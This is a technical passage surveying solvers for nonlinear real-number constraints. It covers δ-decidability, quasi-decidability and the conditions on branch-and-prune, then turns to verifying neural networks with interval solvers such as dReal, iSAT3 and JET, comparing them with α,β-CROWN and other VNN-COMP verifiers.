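The competition also has a track in which a solver must output a satisfying assignment, not just report that one exists. In this track's 2025 QF_NRA results, SMT-RAT came first with 2,090 of 2,777 problems solved, and cvc5 solved 2,017 (SMT-COMP, 2025). A separate 2025 division adds functions that are assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. In that division's single-query track, Yices2 solved 47 of 48 problems, cvc5 solved 37 and SMTInterpol solved 3 (SMT-COMP, *QF_UFNRA (Single Query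 Track)*, 2025).

None of these leading solvers relies mainly on interval splitting. An older table, SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_NRA division* from July 2016, includes raSAT, which does. On 1,356 problems whose correct answers were unknown at the time, Yices2 solved 581, SMT-RAT solved 149, and the two versions of raSAT solved 26 and 28. CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, solved none, and Z3, which ran outside the competition, solved 415. The problems were unusually hard and the solver versions are old, but small differences in engineering can't explain such a large gap between raSAT and Yices2.

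For polynomial problems, the evidence therefore favours algebraic methods and linearisation. It is much less informative about dReal, which does not appear in the 2016 table or among the leaders in the later ones. Solvers in the competition are expected to answer "sat" or "unsat", and dReal's δ-sat answer is neither. The competition's polynomial divisions also leave out the sines, exponentials and differential equations that are the main reason to use an interval solver.

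## What a solver's answer guarantees

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every formula over the real numbers that uses only addition and multiplication. No algorithm can do this once sine is allowed, because sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer. A formula can then state that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and no algorithm can decide whether that is true for every polynomial. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, note that any periodic function causes the same difficulty.

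This encoding fails if every variable has a bounded range, because a bounded range contains only finitely many integers. But the problem is still undecidable for computable functions in general, meaning functions that a program can approximate as accurately as needed. For any computer program, let c = 2⁻ⁿ if it halts after n steps, and c = 0 if it never halts. Running the program for k steps gives c to within 2⁻ᵏ, so c is computable. Deciding whether c = 0 would mean deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

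A slightly weaker question is easy to answer, because running the program for ten steps is enough to show either that c is not zero or that it is at most 0.001. If the program halts in that time, c is positive; otherwise, c is at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

### Two answers and a tolerance

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, apply this idea to whole formulas. Every variable has a bounded range, every function is computable, and the user chooses a tolerance δ > 0. The δ-weakening of a formula replaces each equation f = 0 by |f| ≤ δ and each inequality g ≥ 0 by g ≥ −δ. In their paper on SMT solving from the same year, Gao and colleagues call a solver δ-complete if it always stops and correctly returns one of two answers:

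- unsat: the original formula has no solution.
- δ-sat: the δ-weakening has a solution.

Any solution of the formula also solves its δ-weakening, which leaves three cases:

| Original formula | δ-weakening | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | satisfiable | δ-sat |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | either |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | unsat |

For example, x(1 − x) ≥ 0.26 has no solution on [0, 1], because the left side never exceeds 0.25. With δ = 0.001, the weakening x(1 − x) ≥ 0.259 has no solution either, so the solver must return unsat. With δ = 0.02, the weakening is x(1 − x) ≥ 0.24, which x = 1/2 satisfies, so either answer is correct.

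An "unsat" answer is exact, so it can prove a property, assuming the solver has no errors (which a checked proof can confirm). A "δ-sat" answer leaves open whether the formula has a solution.

Gao and colleagues argue that a δ-sat answer is still useful for safety questions. It means that either the system is unsafe or a perturbation of size δ would make it unsafe, and they doubt that anyone should call such a system safe. This argument does not apply to pure mathematics, where a theorem is true even if it holds by a tiny margin. They suggest trying again with a smaller δ in that case.

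A smaller δ helps prove a true claim only if the claim holds with some margin. The claim x(1 − x) ≤ 1/4 is true but has no margin, because the two sides are equal at x = 1/2. Its negation, x(1 − x) > 1/4, has no solution, but x = 1/2 satisfies the weakened form x(1 − x) > 1/4 − δ for every positive δ. A δ-complete solver may therefore return δ-sat however small δ is.

Gao and colleagues call a formula δ-robust if changing it by a small amount δ does not alter its truth value. A δ-complete solver decides every such formula correctly. Gao and colleagues believe that projects like Flyspeck implicitly assume this kind of robustness when they use numerical methods. But they prove that whenever a theory is undecidable, so is the question of which of its formulas are robust, so in general nobody can check in advance that δ is small enough.

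### Why the weaker question is decidable

Gao and colleagues prove that δ-complete solvers exist by describing one that tests a finite grid of points. It relies on a modulus of continuity, a rule that gives, for any desired output accuracy, how close two inputs must be to achieve it. Every computable function on a closed, bounded box has a modulus that a program can compute. For one equation f = 0, the procedure is:

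1. Rescale every variable to [0, 1]. Use the modulus to find a distance ε such that f changes by less than δ/4 between any two points less than ε apart.
2. Choose a grid so fine that every point of the box is less than ε from a grid point.
3. Compute f at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. If any computed value is less than δ/2 from zero, return δ-sat. Otherwise, return unsat.

If some computed value is less than δ/2 from zero, the true value at that grid point is less than δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8 from zero, so the point satisfies the δ-weakening. If no computed value is that close to zero, |f| is at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 at every grid point. Between grid points, |f| can fall by less than δ/4, so it stays above δ/8 everywhere and f has no zero in the box.

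The gap between 5δ/8 and δ allows for ranges that exclude their endpoints. A grid point may lie on an excluded endpoint, but by continuity a nearby point inside the range also satisfies |f| < δ. For formulas with "and" and "or", the procedure evaluates the logic at each grid point, using the same margins for every function.

For the equation x(1 − x) − 0.26 = 0 on [0, 1], the slope of the left side never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so ε = δ/4 works. With δ = 0.04, a grid of 101 points is enough. The left side equals −0.01 at x = 1/2, and the computed value there is less than 0.015 from zero, which is below δ/2 = 0.02, so the procedure returns δ-sat. With δ = 0.008, the procedure uses 501 points. All the computed values are then more than 0.009 from zero, which is above δ/2 = 0.004, so it returns unsat.

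With 101 points per variable, a six-variable problem would need about 10¹² evaluations. The proof shows that the question is decidable, but a practical solver has to avoid evaluating most of the grid points.

### Complexity of the weaker question

The problem is in NP for functions such as exp and sine because a nondeterministic machine can guess one point on the same grid and check it. The point's coordinates need only polynomially many digits, and evaluating the functions there takes polynomial time.

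This result applies to classes of formulas whose ranges all lie within one fixed interval and whose functions all come from one fixed, finite list. The list limits how deeply functions can be nested. Without such a limit, evaluation can take a great deal of computation. For example, exp(exp(exp(2))) has 703 digits before the decimal point, and applying exp once more gives a number with more than 10⁷⁰² digits.

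To show that the problem is also NP-hard, Gao and colleagues encode logical formulas as real constraints. Each true-or-false variable p becomes a real variable x with the constraint "x = 0 or x = 1". The condition p becomes x ≤ 0, and "not p" becomes x ≥ 1. If δ is below 1/2, the weakened versions of these conditions cannot both hold, so the solver's answer settles the original logical formula. (The paper uses x < 0 and x > 1, but neither is compatible with x being 0 or 1. Allowing equality repairs the proof.)

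The PSPACE result for differential equations applies when their right-hand sides are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a constant times the change in their inputs. A program can approximate the solutions in polynomial memory, but for some equations approximating them is PSPACE-complete. The δ-satisfiability problem is therefore in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete for some equations.

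Gao and colleagues extend these results to formulas with "for all". For formulas with exp and sine, each switch between "there is" and "for all" raises the upper bound on complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that begins with NP. With differential equations, the problem stays in PSPACE however many switches there are. Deciding formulas with both quantifiers over true-or-false variables is already PSPACE-complete, so differential equations do not raise the complexity class.

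### Conditions on branch-and-prune

Gao and colleagues also analyze branch-and-prune. Their version splits a box until every side is narrower than some ε, then returns δ-sat if contraction has not emptied the box. They prove that a suitable ε exists if and only if the contractor meets three conditions. The table gives each condition for a constraint f = 0 on a box B, with an example of what can happen without it.

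| Condition | Possible failure without it |
|---|---|
| The result lies inside B. | A contractor that always returns the initial box keeps the search running forever. |
| If the result is not empty, the enclosure of f on it contains zero. | For x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1], the contractor returns the single point x = 1, and the solver returns δ-sat. |
| The result contains every zero of f in B. | A contractor that empties every box makes the solver return unsat even for x = 0. |

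In the second example, the paper counts the result as a failure for every δ below 2, since x² + 1 equals 2 at the returned point. The answer "δ-sat" itself is wrong only for δ below 1, because x = 0 satisfies |x² + 1| ≤ δ when δ is at least 1.

The "only if" half of the theorem is too strong as stated. The examples show that a contractor that breaks a condition can fail, but some such contractors still lead to correct answers. For instance, a contractor might leave boxes unchanged until they are narrower than ε and only then contract them properly. This breaks the second condition on any wide box whose enclosure excludes zero, but the solver splits that box unnecessarily and still returns a correct answer.

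### From an enclosure to the function itself

The other half of the proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that if f varies by less than δ on a box and the enclosure of f there contains zero, then |f| is less than δ throughout the box. This claim can fail because an enclosure can be wider than the range of f, so it may contain zero even if f is never near zero on the box.

Daumas and colleagues' library, for example, bounds the sine by [−1, 1] on most intervals outside [−π, π]. Suppose a solver used that bound to solve sin(x) = 0 on [4, 5]. The sine stays below −0.75 there, but the bound contains zero on every piece of the interval, however narrow. A contractor that left all these pieces unchanged would meet all three conditions. With δ = 0.001, a solver that stopped at a fixed box width would then wrongly return δ-sat.

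The theorem therefore needs enclosures that tighten as the boxes shrink. In their paper on differential equations, Gao and colleagues require the width of the enclosure to be at most the larger of δ and a constant times the width of the box. Kong and colleagues instead change the second condition to require that, if a non-empty result is narrower than ε, every point in it satisfies the constraint to within cε, for some constant c. Choosing ε below δ/c then makes δ-sat correct. Natural interval extensions built from tight rules for continuous operations tighten in exact arithmetic, so the gap does not affect most ordinary formulas.

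The algorithm that Gao and colleagues published in 2014 avoids the gap by testing the width of the enclosure, as dReal does, instead of the width of the box. With the loose sine bound, the enclosure stays 2 wide, so the solver never stops splitting. Loose enclosures can thus prevent the solver from finishing, but they cannot make it return a false δ-sat, which would be a more dangerous failure for a verifier.

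### How narrow the boxes must become

A Lipschitz constant L for a function f indicates how finely a solver may have to split the input box. If no input changes by more than w, f changes by at most Lw, so f varies by less than δ on any box narrower than δ/L. If the solver's enclosure can be up to k times as wide as Lw, the box must be k times narrower to guarantee an enclosure narrower than δ. The table gives δ/L for three functions with δ = 0.001.

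| Function | Lipschitz constant L | Box width δ/L |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1000x | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| exp(x) on [0, 10] | about 22,000 | about 0.000000045 |

Halving [0, 1] about 20 times gives the width required for 1000x. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds only about ten halvings per variable to reach any one box. But covering the whole region with boxes of this width takes on the order of (L/δ)ⁿ boxes in n variables. Contraction and adaptive splitting usually avoid most of them.

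The tolerance limits the error in f, not the distance to a solution. The only solution of x¹⁰ = 0 is x = 0, but x = 0.5 satisfies the equation to within 0.001, because 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098.

### The tolerance depends on how the formula is written

Multiplying an equation by a nonzero constant can change its δ-weakening, even though the solutions stay the same. The equation x² + 0.0005 = 0 has no real solution, but with δ = 0.001 a solver may return δ-sat, since the left side is 0.0005 at x = 0. Multiplying the equation by 10 makes the left side at least 0.005 everywhere, so with the same δ the solver must return unsat.

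Splitting a calculation into several equations can have a much larger effect. Consider the 20 equations

x₁ = 2x₀, x₂ = 2x₁, …, x₂₀ = 2x₁₉.

Together they say that x₂₀ = 2²⁰x₀. In the δ-weakening, each equation can be off by δ, and every later step doubles the errors made so far. If x₀ = 0 and every error is +δ, then x₁ = δ, x₂ = 3δ and x₃ = 7δ. In general, xₖ = (2ᵏ − 1)δ, so the final value is

x₂₀ = (2²⁰ − 1)δ = 1,048,575δ.

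With δ = 0.001, this is about 1,049. Replacing x₀ with 0 makes the starting value exact. If we also require x₂₀ ≥ 1,000 and let the other variables range over [0, 2,000], the formula has no solution, because the exact equations give x₂₀ = 0. This is 1,000 short of the constraint, yet δ-sat is a correct answer. If the single equation x₂₀ = 1,048,576 × 0 replaces the chain, only unsat is correct. To keep the final error in the chained version below 0.001, δ would have to be less than about 10⁻⁹.

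This limits what is guaranteed, but a solver may still do better in practice. A forward-backward contractor would set each variable in the chain to zero in turn and return unsat. In harder problems, contraction may not determine whether the constraints are satisfiable, and then the tolerance matters.

The same effect can occur in bounded model checking, where each stage of a system's motion has its own variables and equations. In a δ-sat answer, the end of one stage can be off by δ, and an unstable system magnifies this error in later stages. If each step halved the value instead of doubling it, the total error after any number of steps would stay below 2δ. A δ-sat path through many stages is therefore more convincing if a separate simulation reproduces it, as one did for the heart model. The perturbation applies to the formula's terms, so it may not correspond to any disturbance the real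 system could experience.

### Quasi-decidability

Franek and colleagues propose a different guarantee, which doesn't require the user to choose a tolerance. Any answer from a quasi-decision procedure is correct for the exact formula. The procedure must stop if the formula is robust, but it may run forever otherwise. A formula is robust if there is some ε > 0 such that changing its functions by less than ε never changes its truth value.

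The equation sin(x) = 0 on [−1, 1] is robustly satisfiable, because sin(x) is well below 0 at x = −1 and well above 0 at x = 1. The equation sin(x) = 1 on [1, 2] also has a solution, but it is not robustly satisfiable, because raising the right-hand side to 1.001 removes the solution. A quasi-decision procedure must decide whether the first equation has a solution, but it may run forever on the second.

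Their procedure checks the formula on boxes of a given width. It uses intervals to rule out solutions and a number called the topological degree to prove that solutions exist. If the result is inconclusive, it halves the width and tries again. For one function on an interval, the degree is 1 or −1 if the function has opposite signs at the two ends, and 0 if the signs are the same. In higher dimensions the degree can be any integer, and a non-zero degree still proves that a solution exists.

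The equations x² − y² = 0 and 2xy = 0 have only the solution (0, 0). As (x, y) travels once around the origin, the vector (x² − y², 2xy) turns around it twice, so the degree is 2. A small perturbation cannot change the number of turns, which makes the solution robust. An interval Newton method cannot confirm it, because all the derivatives are zero at the origin. Two standard existence tests, Miranda's and Borsuk's theorems, also fail, because Miranda's applies only when the degree is 1 or −1 and Borsuk's only when it is odd.

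The result covers statements built from systems of equations and inequalities using "and", "or" and "for all". Each system must have either no equations or at least as many equations as variables bound by "there is". Franek and colleagues prove that no quasi-decision procedure exists without this restriction if the functions include all piecewise linear ones and the procedure can access the functions only through enclosures. They leave open whether this impossibility result still holds if the procedure is also given the functions' formulas. They present the algorithm only as a proof and do not claim it is efficient.

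This guarantee also depends on how the formula is written. The equation x − 1 = 0 on [0, 2] is robust, but "x − 1 = 0 and x − 1 = 0" is not, because a perturbation can change one copy without changing the other.

In 2012, Gao and colleagues wrote that their result essentially agreed with an earlier version of this work on formulas without "for all". Franek and colleagues, however, point out that Gao and colleagues treat t = 0 as −|t| ≥ 0, which an arbitrarily small change can make false everywhere. Gao and colleagues' method therefore cannot prove even that x = 0 has a solution on [−10, 10], although the sign change of x there proves it immediately.

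### Turning δ-sat into sat

For inequalities, a δ-complete solver can prove that an exact solution exists if the user first makes the constraints stricter by δ. For example, to show that xy ≥ 3 and x + y ≤ 3.5 have a common solution, the user can set δ = 0.001 and give the solver xy ≥ 3.001 and x + y ≤ 3.499. A δ-sat answer means some point violates each stricter constraint by at most 0.001, so that point satisfies the original inequalities exactly. This works only if the stricter constraints still have a solution.

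The method fails for equations, which cannot be tightened, but a δ-sat box shows where to look for a solution. For the earlier equation sin(x) + cos(y) = z, dReal returned a box near x = 1.2474, y = 8.9294 and z = 0.0684. Fixing y and z at these values leaves an equation in x alone. The difference sin(x) + cos(y) − z is about −0.00015 at x = 1.247 and about 0.00016 at x = 1.248. Interval evaluation can confirm these signs, and by the intermediate value theorem an exact solution then lies between these two values of x.

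With several equations, a program can similarly fix variables until there are as many left as there are equations. It can then use an interval Newton test or compute the topological degree. A poor choice of fixed values can remove every solution, so a failed test does not show that the original system has none.

Solutions that disappear under small changes to the equations need other methods. The interval Newton test cannot confirm the solution of x² = 0, and neither can the degree test, because x² does not change sign there. Algebraic methods can settle such cases for polynomials. For non-robust formulas with functions such as sine, Franek and colleagues see systematic heuristics as the only option for automatic proof, and cite MetiTarski as a successful example.

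## Giving a neural network to an interval solver

An interval solver can handle a neural network without special theory, because each step of the network is an elementary operation with a known interval rule. A solver such as dReal or iSAT3 can take the network as a list of equations and search for a counterexample. So far this has worked only for small networks, mostly with a few inputs.

### One equation per neuron

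Tsao and Talbot write the whole problem as a set of constraints, with separate variables for each neuron's weighted sum and its output:

- zᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ for each weighted sum, where the weights w and constants b come from training;
- aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ) for each ReLU;
- a lower and an upper limit for each input;
- the negation of the property.

The outputs aᵢ of one layer are the inputs xᵢ of the next. Suppose a classifier with three classes should choose class 0 everywhere in the input box. The property is that y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂, so the last constraint is its negation, "y₀ ≤ y₁ or y₀ ≤ y₂".

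VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, also specifies each problem by the conditions a counterexample must meet. The slides *Verification of Neural Networks* give a small example in the competition's VNN-LIB format, where a counterexample is an input in [−1, 1] with an output of at least 100. The answer "unsat" proves that the output stays below 100 on that interval.

Many solvers treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases. The slides write it as "if z ≤ 0 then 0, else z", which gives an SMT solver one logical decision per neuron. A mixed-integer programming solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, uses an extra variable t that is 0 or 1. If z lies in [l, u] and l < 0 < u, the constraints are

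a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ut, a ≤ z − l(1 − t).

Setting t = 1 forces a = z, and setting t = 0 forces a = 0. An interval solver doesn't need t or a decision about its value, because it has a contractor for max. For a sigmoid network, the equation a = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) replaces a = max(0, z).

### A network with two neurons

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its true range on [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Interval evaluation puts each ReLU in [0, 1] and their sum in [0, 2]. The upper bound is too high because a sum of 2 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = −1 in the second.

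One split at 0 removes the error:

| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |

On each half, one neuron is always zero and the other is linear, so x effectively occurs only once.

Contraction can also prove some properties here without a split. To show that y stays below 1.5, the solver adds the constraint y ≥ 1.5. Since neither neuron exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.5. This is only possible for the first neuron if x ≥ 0.5 and for the second if x ≤ −0.5, so there is no counterexample. The same argument works for every limit above 1, whereas forward evaluation alone only works for limits above 2.

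### Why splitting the inputs is enough

A general constraint solver may split the range of any variable. In a network, the inputs determine every other value, so Tsao and Talbot split only the inputs. As an input box shrinks towards a point, the interval for each neuron shrinks towards a single value. If the output stays away from the forbidden values by some margin, splitting the inputs into small enough boxes will prove the property. If the output just touches the boundary of the forbidden values, a few tiny boxes may remain undecided.

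This restriction keeps the number of directions small for some networks. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 neurons but only five inputs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The restriction helps much less for an image classifier with 784 inputs, where splitting on the sign of a neuron's weighted sum may be more effective.

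### A cart-pole controller in iSAT3

An early attempt is *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), by Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues. Their network controls a cart that moves along a rail while balancing a pole. The network has two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons. Its four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and its output is the force on the cart. The researchers wanted to determine which states the system can reach after a given number of 20-millisecond steps.

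iSAT3 does not support differential equations, so Scheibler and colleagues replaced the cart's motion with a numerical approximation that divides each step into ten smaller ones. A proof therefore covers the approximation, not the exact motion. Written out as elementary operations, the model had over 400 constraints.

The solver handled only three steps, or 0.06 seconds of motion, within the 15-minute limit. Scheibler and colleagues then added special functions to iSAT3 that treat the whole network as one operation and each part of the cart's motion over one step as another. The table compares iSAT3 with and without these functions on the simpler of the two properties. The counts include the logical variables that iSAT3 creates for bounds during the search.

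| Steps | Elementary operations: seconds | Elementary operations: variables | Special functions: seconds | Special functions: variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 46,907 | 0.34 | 145 |
| 2 | 95 | 116,497 | 0.36 | 253 |
| 3 | 660 | 187,804 | 0.40 | 361 |
| 10 | out of memory | 16.7 million | 0.70 | 1,417 |
| 500 | out of memory | 16.7 million | 75 | 69,037 |

The gain came from hiding intermediate results. With the special functions, the solver tracks only five quantities per step: the four inputs and the force.

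Scheibler and colleagues give two reasons why the first version was slow. The solver discards new bounds that improve too little on the old ones, which leaves the ranges loose and forces more splits. It also processes constraints in a poor order. For example, if h₁ = x + h₂ and h₂ = x², then when the range of x changes, the solver may update h₁, then h₂, and then h₁ again because h₂ has changed. With hundreds of constraints linked in this way, it repeats a lot of work.

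The longer runs needed more than double precision, because the intervals widen with every operation. The 500-step run used 1,024-bit numbers. On the harder property, which requires reasoning from outputs back to inputs, the largest test covered only ten steps and took 1.74 seconds. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that they could still handle only very basic safety properties over short times.

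### A perception network in dReal

A network that interprets images is hard to verify because no formula describes a set of inputs such as every picture of a road with the lane marker two metres away. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) replaces the missing formula with a second network, the decoder. The decoder takes a car's distance from the marker and its angle to the marker, and produces a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. The network under test then uses the picture to estimate the distance.

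The two networks together form one function with two inputs. The decoder has two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a final sigmoid layer. The perception network averages the picture down to 8 by 8 pixels and passes it through 64 neurons with hyperbolic tangent (tanh) activation. The property to verify was that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and gave each cell to dReal. dReal proved the property on 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. It took less time to find a counterexample than to complete a proof. The run took 208 hours with up to five cells in progress at once, so the average could be as high as 2.6 hours per cell.

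In a second experiment, the decoder had a third input that controlled a gap in the painted line, and the allowed error was 0.5 metres. Of 242 cells, dReal proved 89, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided.

The proofs cover only pictures that the decoder can produce, not real camera images. The decoder's pictures scored 0.823 against the simulator images used for training, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Real camera images may differ more.

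Serrano and colleagues chose a low-dimensional input partly because verifiers scale poorly to the space of all images, which here would have 256 dimensions. They still called poor scaling the main drawback of their method. Verifying a network with two inputs and fewer than 200 hidden neurons took days, even after they cut the input region into 400 pieces by hand.

### JET

Tsao and Talbot presented their solver, JET, at a workshop in July 2026. They describe it as the first interval solver for continuous constraints that runs on a GPU and guarantees correct rounding. It extends Turbo, Talbot's solver for integer problems, and keeps Turbo's decomposition into ternary constraints, which suits GPUs.

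JET uses depth-first branch-and-prune with forward and backward contraction, and always halves the widest input range. After contracting a box, it runs the network on the midpoint of the remaining input ranges. If the result violates the property, JET stops and returns "sat". Otherwise, it sets the box aside as undecided if no side is wider than 10⁻⁶. When the search ends without a counterexample, JET returns "unsat" if it has set no boxes aside and "unknown" if it has. Its "sat" is a stronger result than dReal's δ-sat because it comes with a specific input that violates the property.

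The test problems came from SAT-ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark for catching errors in verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. Each problem starts from a random logical formula that has 2 to 100 variables and is known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A network with one hidden layer and one input per variable encodes the formula, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For v variables and c clauses, the network has c + 2v hidden neurons. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable problems.

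The inputs range over [0, 1], but only 0 and 1 have a logical meaning. The network enforces this with the expression

x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes. It equals x up to x = 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero at both ends and positive in between. The network's second output combines these expressions, and a counterexample must keep that output at or below zero. Since the output is never negative, every counterexample meets the condition with no margin, and a tiny rounding error in a verifier's bounds can make it discard a real counterexample.

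Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four neural network verifiers on nine problems, three each of small, medium and large size, with a limit of five minutes per problem. "Undecided" in the table includes timeouts, unknown answers and errors.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |
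| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |

All the wrong answers were "unsat" on two small problems that have counterexamples. JET solved only these two problems and timed out on the other seven, including a small one for which NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved that no counterexample exists. JET therefore gave no wrong answers, but it also never completed a proof, and its design is a better reason to trust it than its two correct answers.

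Several of the other verifiers normally start with an attack, a fast search for counterexamples that proves nothing when it fails. Tsao and Talbot disabled the attacks to test constraint solving alone and left most other settings at their defaults, so the comparison does not show how the other verifiers perform in normal use. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had solved the entire SAT-ReLU benchmark in 2025 without a wrong answer, using competition settings that combined attacks with a mixed-integer solver.

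Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding errors. This is plausible given the design of the benchmark and PyRAT's results. PyRAT's GPU version, which doesn't round safely, gave two wrong answers, while its CPU version, which does, gave none. But the CPU version was also much slower and timed out on both of those problems, so the table alone can't show whether the GPU version's wrong answers came from rounding or from another fault.

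The paper describes its results as preliminary and limited. It also calls JET's performance competitive, which is generous because JET solved only two of the nine problems, while NeuralSAT solved eight and Marabou six. The paper does not compare JET with IBEX, the most obvious rival among interval solvers, because IBEX crashed on these problems.

### Why larger networks defeat the method

Tsao and Talbot suspect two causes for JET's timeouts: the growth of the ternary constraint network and the looseness of its intervals. The growth is large for the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 weights each. Every weight adds one multiplication and one addition, so the decomposition has about 26,000 ternary constraints, while the original encoding has about 600 equations, one for each weighted sum and one for each ReLU.

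Splitting a sum into a chain of small constraints does not loosen the forward bounds, but it takes time and memory, and new bounds have to propagate through the chain. Contraction is also weak for sums with many terms, whether or not the solver splits them. Suppose 100 terms each lie in [0, 1] and their sum must be at least L. The other 99 terms can contribute up to 99, so the constraint raises a term's lower bound only if L exceeds 99.

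Intervals also don't record how the values of different neurons depend on each other. In SAT-ReLU, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) lies in [0, 0.5] when x is in [0.5, 1], but interval evaluation gives [0.5, 1] − [0, 1] = [−0.5, 1]. When the network adds up such expressions, an impossible negative value for one input can cancel a positive value for another, so the solver keeps boxes that contain no counterexample.

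The loss of precision builds up from layer to layer. If a neuron has 50 inputs with weights of 0.2 or −0.2, the interval for its weighted sum can be ten times as wide as the interval for each input. Six such layers can widen an interval by a factor of a million. The network may be far less sensitive than this, because positive and negative effects partly cancel, but plain intervals cannot represent that cancellation.

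This widening determines how finely the solver must split the inputs. If intervals widen by a factor of a million, an input box may need sides of 10⁻⁶ to bring the output interval down to a width of 1. A full grid of such boxes over five inputs, each ranging over [0, 1], has 10³⁰ boxes. Contraction and adaptive splitting avoid many of them, but the solver must avoid nearly all of them to finish. Even with perfect enclosures, a network with a large Lipschitz constant L would still need small boxes, of width about δ/L, wherever its output comes close to the limit.

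The number of inputs has the largest effect. Halving each of 784 pixel ranges once creates about 10²³⁶ boxes. The larger SAT-ReLU problems have up to 100 inputs, and choosing half of each input's range amounts to guessing whether each variable in the original formula is true or false. Unlike the search that Tsao and Talbot describe for JET, NeuralSAT learns clauses from failed guesses, as SAT solvers do, which may partly explain its lead on this benchmark.

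Tsao and Talbot plan to reduce these problems by decomposing weighted sums differently and replacing plain intervals with enclosures that record relations between neurons.

### What a general solver can express

An interval solver accepts any activation function for which it has interval rules. Serrano and colleagues gave dReal a single problem containing ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons, using their own program to translate the layers into ordinary equations. Most methods that encode each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases can handle a sigmoid only by approximating it. The advantage of interval solvers has shrunk, since α,β-CROWN also supports sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

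The property can be nonlinear too. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains networks that predict how power flows through an electrical grid, and the predictions must satisfy equations with sines and cosines. The VNN-LIB format could not express these functions, so the benchmark's designers built the equations into the network as extra layers. An interval solver could take the equations directly as constraints. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the format, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations.

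A third advantage is that the solver uses the output constraint throughout the search. In the two-neuron example, this proved the property without a split. Many verifiers only compute bounds from the inputs to the outputs and compare the result with the property at the end.

Some specialised verifiers now also use the output constraint. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses it to shrink the input region. CORA encloses the neurons' values in zonotopes, the sets that affine arithmetic describes, which preserve some of the relations that plain intervals lose. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) reports that on ACAS Xu this kind of refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds because each round of the search took longer, but the longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. CORA solved 99.5% of the problems both with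 and without the refinement.

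## Linear bounds through a whole network

Most specialised network verifiers keep the decomposition into elementary operations, but they bound each operation with two linear functions instead of an interval, which allows terms from different neurons to cancel. The best-known of these verifiers is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes it as a general-purpose bounding engine for nonlinear functions. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal et al., 2026) lists it as the winner of VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025.

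### From intervals to linear functions

Interval bound propagation is the natural interval extension of a network, computed layer by layer. If the input box to an affine layer Wx + b has centre c and a radius for each input, collected in the vector r, then the output box has centre Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Computing this box takes about twice as much work as running the layer once. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used these bounds to train networks whose intervals stay narrow enough to prove robustness.

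ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues published the same year, stores two linear functions of the network's inputs for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound on its value. These symbolic intervals pass through affine layers without losing the relations between neurons. But at a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, ReluVal often replaces the functions with constants. For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], it would return [0, 2], the same as plain intervals. ReluVal then splits the input region to reduce the error.

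CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues also introduced in 2018, bounds every activation function above and below with linear functions, including smooth activations such as the sigmoid. In 2020, the library auto_LiRPA extended this method from layered networks to any expression graph. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, so a user can combine a network with other formulas and bound the result as one function.

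### Substituting backwards

To bound one output of a network, a CROWN-style verifier works through four steps:

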